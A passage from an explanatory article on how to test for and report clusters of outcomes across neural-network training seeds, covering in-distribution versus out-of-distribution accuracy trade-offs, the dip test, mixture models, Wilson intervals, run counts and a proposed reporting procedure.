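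For nearly all the pretrained networks, more passes gave slightly better ID accuracy and worse OOD accuracy. The seed used for retraining made little difference. The checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy would therefore tend to do worse on images from the other hospital.

The researchers then trained another 24,000 classifiers with a method that discourages them from relying on the same features. These classifiers covered a much wider range of scores, which made the trade-off obvious. OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, then fell as ID accuracy rose further.

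This can happen when a feature is helpful in the training data but misleading elsewhere. If most training photographs of one kind of bird have water in the background, a network can improve its ID accuracy by relying on the water, but this will lower its OOD accuracy if the new photographs show the same birds on land. Teney and colleagues call this misspecification, because training for ID accuracy then works against OOD accuracy. In underspecification, which the ambiguous bracket and grammar tasks illustrate, neither solution has higher ID accuracy.

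They argue that earlier studies missed such trade-offs because of which models those studies compared. To demonstrate this, they kept only those of their own 1,000 classifiers that were trained for all ten passes and plotted the results for all ten pretrained networks together. The downward trend disappeared, leaving a narrow vertical band of classifiers with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy.

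They also criticise the study that introduced Spawrious, an image benchmark. The study tuned every method for the best ID performance and then reported no correlation between ID and OOD performance. But all the methods scored 98–99% on the ID test, so ID accuracy varied too little to show a correlation. Excluding unstable runs creates the same problem. Once a researcher has removed every run with a middling or changing score, the remaining runs can't show whether training ever leads to something between the two rules.

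Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets, though the size of the effect varied. In the appendix, they report a clear trade-off when they fine-tuned a small BERT to recognise toxic comments, but a minimal one when they left BERT unchanged and trained only a classifier on top of it. For predicting whether patients would return to hospital, ID and OOD performance mostly rose together. The researchers say it is hard to estimate how common the inverse pattern is, and they aimed to show that its absence cannot be assumed.

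*BOOM* (2025), which compares models that predict molecular properties, also supports using ID accuracy as a rough guide. It found that models with low ID scores had low OOD scores too, but that high ID scores did not guarantee good OOD performance. This fits the practice of removing failed runs by their ID scores but not using those scores to rank the rest.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compared ways of choosing a model when the test contains new combinations of familiar features. ID accuracy was usually a better guide than accuracy on a single held-out combination, but models chosen by ID accuracy were still, on average, about nine points less accurate on the test than the best ones available during training. Selecting runs by ID accuracy may therefore miss much better ones.

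Selecting by ID accuracy can also hide a cluster. The 12 BERTs in Juneja and colleagues' smaller cluster were slightly but fairly consistently worse than the others on MNLI, so keeping only the 50 of the 100 models with the highest MNLI accuracy would probably remove all 12. Average accuracy on the lexical overlap examples would rise, but readers could no longer tell that fine-tuning sometimes produces such models.

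### Which runs to count

Whether researchers discard unstable runs or analyse them separately, the chart of stable runs can be the same. But if they report how many runs were unstable and how those runs scored, as a separate analysis can, readers can still work out the result for all runs. Qin and colleagues analysed unstable runs separately, since their plots include them.

The stable runs are the right ones to look at for finding out which solutions training can settle on. That group should include steady runs that follow neither expected rule, since they may have found a solution the researchers didn't anticipate. Unstable runs can also be informative here. Ahuja and colleagues found parts of a single network that followed each of the two grammar rules, although the whole network scored only 30%.

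When researchers study what causes instability, such as whether mixed training data makes runs less likely to settle, the number of unstable runs is the result they want to explain. Excluding those runs would remove that result.

We need to count all the runs, including the unstable ones, to predict what a new run will do. With training set A, a new run has an estimated 40% chance of settling on the hierarchical rule by the end of training, a 10% chance of settling on the linear rule and a 50% chance of still being unstable. For training set B, the chances are 72%, 18% and 10%.

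Someone with a diagnostic set could keep training new models until one settled on the hierarchical rule. This would take 2.5 runs on average with A and about 1.4 with B, so unstable runs would still increase the amount of training needed. Without a diagnostic set, they couldn't identify the unstable runs, because those runs look normal on familiar data. They would have to use whichever model they got, and the 80% figure for stable runs would make A look twice as reliable as it is.

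## How should clusters be tested for and reported?

A statistical test can show that OOD accuracy has two peaks, but not that the runs learned two different solutions. Researchers can get stronger evidence by checking whether runs in the same group make the same mistakes, whether the groups remain when accuracy is replaced with a continuous score, and whether loss barriers separate the groups' weights. They also need more runs than most studies have, and need to account for all of them in the report.

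### The dip test

The usual test for more than one peak is the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985) introduced in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*. Let F(x) be the share of runs that score x or less. The dip is the largest gap between F and the single-peaked distribution G that comes closest to it:

D = min over G of max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|.

Suppose 20% of runs score 0% and 80% score 100%. F jumps from 0 to 0.2 at an accuracy of 0%, stays flat, and jumps to 1 at 100%. MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic; Handout I* (2015) defines a single-peaked distribution in a way that allows a spike at the peak, so G can match the jump at 100%, but it can't have a second spike at 0%. The closest G passes halfway up that jump, which leaves a gap of 0.1. For two tight groups, the dip is always half the smaller group's share.

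Researchers get a p-value by comparing the observed dip with the dips of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, in which every score in a range is equally likely. Hartigan and Hartigan chose this distribution because, in large samples, it is the single-peaked distribution that is hardest to tell from one with several peaks. The test therefore gives few false alarms, but it misses many real clusters.

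The dip test can even miss a perfect split. If 45 of 50 runs score 100% and the other five score 0%, the dip is 0.05, but significance with 50 runs requires a dip of about 0.07. The same 90/10 split would need roughly 100 runs to be significant. *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality* (Maechler and Ringach, 2025), the manual for a widely used version of the test, gives an example with two bell-shaped groups of 50 points whose means are three standard deviations apart, where the result is usually not significant.

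In a simulation with 31,000 points, *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* found that the test became significant once two equal groups were about 2.4 standard deviations apart. Equal bell-shaped groups less than two standard deviations apart combine into a single peak, so no test for peaks can detect them, however many runs there are.

With three runs or fewer, the dip statistic always takes its lowest possible value, so the test can't detect clusters. For four runs that score 0%, 0%, 100% and 100%, the software returns a p-value of zero, but this is not a good reason to rely on four runs. The p-value is zero because random draws from a continuous uniform distribution never form two exactly tied pairs.

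### Mixture models

A mixture model describes the scores as a blend of several groups, usually bell-shaped ones. With two groups, the density is

f(x) = w · N(x; μ₁, σ₁) + (1 − w) · N(x; μ₂, σ₂),

where w is the first group's share of runs, and each N is a bell curve with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Fitting the model gives an estimate of each group's size, which the dip test doesn't provide. It can also pick out groups that overlap too much to form separate peaks.

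To decide between one group and two, researchers often choose the model with the lower Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is 2k − 2 ln L for a model with k adjustable numbers and likelihood L. One bell curve has two adjustable numbers and a blend of two has five, so the blend has the lower AIC only if it raises ln L by more than three.

This method's weakness is that it assumes each group is bell-shaped. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a single group of good runs often has many scores near 100% and a tail of lower ones. Two bell curves fit that lopsided shape better than one, even when there is only one group. If several runs score exactly 100%, one curve can also narrow to a spike at that score, which increases the likelihood without limit.

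Psychologists face the same problem when they use reaction times to tell whether people use one mental process or two. Freeman and Dale (2012), in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, simulated samples of 250 to 2,000 responses. When a sample contained only one group, the dip test never detected two, but the comparison by AIC did in 81% of cases. Four fifths of the simulation settings produced skewed data, which probably explains much of that figure.

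Because the dip test is cautious, it detected only 58% of the samples that did contain two groups. With 2,000 responses and no added skew, the groups had to be about three standard deviations apart for the test to detect them when they were equal in size, and about five when the smaller group made up 10% of the responses.

A third measure, the bimodality coefficient, is (s² + 1)/k, where s is the skewness (how lopsided the scores are) and k is the kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). Values above 0.555 suggest two peaks. The coefficient equals 1 for any population with only two scores, so it would flag the 90/10 split that the dip test misses. But it wrongly flagged 21% of Freeman and Dale's single-group samples. *Good things peak in pairs* recommends using it with the dip test, and looking at the distribution when the two disagree.

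### Two peaks from one trait

Suppose each run has a trait z that follows a single bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that z sets the run's accuracy:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−5z)).

A run with an average z scores 50%, while runs half a standard deviation below and above average score 8% and 92%. Accuracy is below 10% when 5z is less than −ln 9, which means z is less than −0.44, and 33% of a bell curve lies below that point. So about a third of runs score below 10%, a third score above 90%, and the rest fall in between.

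With enough runs, the dip test would correctly detect two peaks here. But the runs differ only in how much of one trait they have, and nothing divides them into two kinds. The peaks come from the steep curve that converts the trait into accuracy. If we replace the 5 in that curve with a 1, only 1.4% of runs score below 10%, and accuracy has a single peak at 50%.

Something similar could happen in the grammar models. Ahuja and colleagues found that some parts of a single network followed one rule and other parts followed the other. Here, z would be the difference in strength between those parts. If the network's answer depends on which is stronger, a small difference could decide the answer for nearly every sentence of the same type. The runs' behaviour would then fall into two groups even though z varied smoothly across runs.

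### Evidence beyond the peaks

It makes sense to check first that the runs really differ. Jordan gives a formula that removes the part of the variance that comes from luck with particular test examples. If Var(A) is the variance of accuracy across runs, and Var(Cᵢ) is the variance across runs of whether example i is answered correctly, then for n examples the real variance is estimated as

n/(n − 1) × [Var(A) − (1/n²) Σ Var(Cᵢ)].

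If 80% of runs score 100% on 1,000 examples and the other 20% score 0%, Var(A) is 0.16, and only 0.00016 of that is due to luck. But the single trait described above would also produce a large real variance, so this formula can't show whether the runs form groups.

Answers to individual examples are more informative than overall accuracies. Two bracket networks that each score 55% with independent errors would agree on 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of strings, whereas two that both judge by the first symbol would agree on all of them. This kind of comparison revealed Li and colleagues' first-symbol cluster, which a chart of accuracies would not have shown.

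High agreement between runs is less informative when their accuracy is near 0% or 100%. On a test with two possible answers, two runs that each score 95% must agree on at least 90% of the examples, whatever they have learned. It is better to check whether such runs make the same few errors.

Error patterns can also help distinguish runs that vary in a single skill from runs that follow two different rules. If runs differ only in one skill, a better run should do at least as well as a worse one on every kind of example. Juneja and colleagues instead found that their larger group of BERTs did better on the lexical overlap examples and worse on the constituent ones, which is hard to explain by one general skill.

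A continuous score can show whether the steep curve is responsible for the peaks. For question formation, a natural choice is the log-odds,

ln(probability of the main auxiliary / probability of the first auxiliary),

averaged over the diagnostic sentences. If the average log-odds is proportional to z, it follows a single bell curve even when accuracy has two peaks. The clusters in Zhao and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment passed this kind of check, since the loss still had two peaks (p < 0.001 on the dip test).

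The number of peaks still depends on the scale, because stretching one part of an axis and squeezing another can create or remove a peak. But an empty range stays empty under any change of scale. A wide gap is therefore better evidence of clusters than a shallow dip between two peaks, provided nobody created the gap by excluding runs.

Another check is to compare the models' weights using the convexity gap, which measures how much the loss rises along the straight line between two models. If there are two solutions, the gap should be small within each group and large between them. We might expect it to grow gradually with the difference in accuracy if there is only one trait. A rise in loss between models isn't enough on its own to establish two solutions, as Kwok and colleagues' results with image classifiers show.

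### How many runs are needed?

If a solution appears in a share p of runs, the probability that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a solution that appears in 10% of runs, five runs all miss it with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 29 runs, the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is at most 0.05.

One unusual run could be an isolated accident, as in several of the small studies described earlier. The last column of the table therefore gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a solution at least three times, enough to check whether the runs that found it resemble each other.

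| Share of runs with the solution | Chance that five runs all miss it | Runs needed to see it once | Runs needed to see it three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 | 11 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 | 30 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 | 61 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 | 124 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 | 628 |

Estimating how common a solution is takes more runs than finding it. Suppose it appears in 4 of 50 runs, or 8%. The familiar formula for a 95% interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.5% to 15.5%, but it is unreliable for small counts. The Wilson interval is better. With observed share p̂ and z = 1.96 (here the usual multiplier for 95%, not the trait above), its limits are

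[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

If 4 of 50 runs show the solution, this gives an interval of about 3% to 19%, so the solution could be rare or appear in nearly one run in five. With the same share of 400 runs (32), the interval narrows to about 6% to 11%. If none of 50 runs shows the solution, the upper limit is still 7%.

### When averaging hides the groups

All these calculations assume that the OOD score can distinguish the solutions. Suppose half the diagnostic examples are of one kind and half of another. Some runs get all of the first kind right and all of the second wrong, and the other runs do the reverse. Every run scores 50%, so the distribution of overall accuracy has a single narrow peak even though the runs fall into two distinct groups.

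*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a large study of image and text classifiers, shows how much averaging can hide. Researchers often find that models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, and some take this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. To test whether the pattern holds for all OOD examples, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, recorded which examples each model got right, and used an algorithm to search for a subset of examples on which the correlation was as negative as possible.

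One task was to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any medical finding, with OOD images from a hospital system not used in training. Across models, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 OOD images. On a subset of 55,000 of those images (77%), it was −0.60, so models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on most of the OOD images.

A search for negative correlations might find them by chance, so the researchers measured the correlation on models they had not used in the search. Using different types of network for the search and the test changed the strength of the correlation but not their conclusion. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the search had not merely selected difficult images.

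These subsets varied a lot in size. For PACS, a set of pictures in different artistic styles, a subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only about 6% of the OOD images. The researchers could rarely say what the selected images had in common.

Juneja and colleagues' models differed in architecture, pretraining and settings as well as in seed, so the study is not evidence of clusters among runs that differ only in seed, but averaging causes the same problem. HANS includes examples on which their two groups of models have opposite strengths, so the difference between the groups partly cancels out in a single HANS score. Researchers should therefore choose the kinds of OOD example in advance and report a separate score for each. If they search for a subset that reveals clusters, they should test it on new runs.

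### A reporting procedure

The following procedure is for an experiment in which only the seed varies. Before training, researchers would write down the number of runs, the diagnostic sets, and the criteria for sorting runs into outcomes. The criteria include a cut-off for total variation (TV), calculated over the last third of training, and limits on accuracy for each expected rule. Runs that haven't learned the training task would count as a separate outcome.

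The TV cut-off should be high enough that chance alone can't make a steady run look unstable. With 1,000 diagnostic sentences, chance can produce a TV of about 0.018, so 0.03 would be a reasonable main cut-off. Researchers could repeat the analysis at 0.02 and 0.05, and should report any change in the conclusions.

The main chart would show each run as a dot, with final accuracy on one axis and TV on the other, in a separate panel for each kind of OOD example. Final accuracy would be the average over, say, the last ten checkpoints. A thin line through each dot could show the run's lowest and highest accuracy over those checkpoints, which would distinguish a run that stays at 50% from one that alternates between 0% and 100%.

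Next comes a table of outcomes with all the runs in the denominator, since the shares among stable runs alone don't predict what a new run will do. Here is an invented example with 50 runs:

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| settled on the hierarchical rule | 24 | 48% | 35–61% |
| settled on the linear rule | 4 | 8% | 3–19% |
| settled on something else | 6 | 12% | 6–24% |
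| unstable | 15 | 30% | 19–44% |
| failed to learn the task | 1 | 2% | 0–10% |

A dip test should include all the runs that learned the task, because excluding unstable runs can itself create two peaks. Researchers can still show the stable runs separately, as long as they don't use a p-value from those runs alone as evidence of two solutions.

Finally, the researchers would train some of the unstable runs for longer, perhaps twice as long. They should pick these runs at random, because choosing the ones that already seem close to settling would overstate how often unstable runs settle. Extending a few settled runs would also show whether they stay settled. The researchers need to plan these extensions before training starts, because raising the learning rate after it has fallen to zero could itself disturb a settled run.

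Most of the procedure adds little work beyond the runs themselves, except for saving and testing checkpoints. Publishing each run's seed, its accuracy at every checkpoint and its answers to individual examples would let others try different cut-offs.

### Published advice on seeds

Most advice on seeds is about comparing average performance, and studies still commonly use three seeds. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation over three seeds, and calls a difference significant only if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation. It warns that three seeds can establish only "the absence of a *large* effect". When outcomes are bimodal, three seeds can't reliably establish even that, because a method that fails completely in 10% of runs has a 73% chance of showing no failures in three runs.

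*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends starting with a pilot of about ten seeds. For a paired comparison, which uses the same seeds for both methods, researchers estimate the standard deviation s of the difference and choose the smallest improvement Δ that matters to them. They then need about 7.8 × (s/Δ)² seeds for an 80% chance of detecting that improvement.

This works well for bell-shaped differences, but a pilot can badly mislead when a minority of runs behave differently. Suppose one method always scores 100%, and the other scores 0% in 10% of runs and 100% in the rest. The true s is 30 points, so detecting the ten-point difference in means takes about 71 seeds. But a ten-seed pilot has a 35% chance of including no bad run, which would make its estimate of s zero and the calculated number of seeds far too low.

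The same guide favours plots that show individual seeds, because a box plot hides the shape of the distribution. If results are bimodal, with half the runs scoring 0% and half scoring 100%, the box stretches across the whole scale, just as it might if the scores were widely spread.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares agents with two different architectures in small grid worlds, comes closer to the procedure above. It used the same 30 seeds for both architectures, three from a pilot and 27 generated by a stated rule, and fixed them in a plan written before any of the study's runs. With 30 runs per architecture, a solution that 10% of runs reach has a 96% chance of appearing at least once. The analysis also separates differences between seeds from differences between maps and from noise in the evaluation. One term measures whether particular seeds do better on particular maps, as they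 might if the runs had found two solutions with different strengths. But it's impossible to tell from a variance whether the seeds form two groups, so a chart of individual runs would still be necessary.

*The MultiBERTs* provides 25 pretrained BERTs and the Multi-Bootstrap, a method for drawing conclusions from them. The method repeatedly resamples both the seeds and the test examples with replacement, recalculating the mean each time. The spread of those means shows how uncertain the result is.

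Resampling both seeds and test examples matters because resampling only one can give a lower p-value. In one comparison of two ways to reduce gender bias, the p-value was 0.132 when both were resampled, 0.005 when only seeds were, and 0.053 when only test examples were. Reporting one score isn't enough, because it can miss variation across seeds. In the same study, accuracy on the bias test stayed close to 63% across pretraining seeds, while the correlation that measured bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

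The Multi-Bootstrap summarises runs by their mean, which can be a score that no run achieved. Researchers could apply the same resampling to the share of runs with each outcome, but resampling can't produce an outcome that the original sample lacks. If none of the 25 BERTs showed a particular solution, no resample would either, and the interval would run from 0% to 0%, whereas the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 13%.

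Each of those BERTs took about four and a half days to pretrain on 16 of Google's specialised chips, so even 29 runs, one after another, would have taken more than four months on that hardware. Researchers usually can't train larger models as many times as the table above requires. Those who can train only five can still report each run separately and state that a solution found in 10% of runs would probably not have appeared among them.
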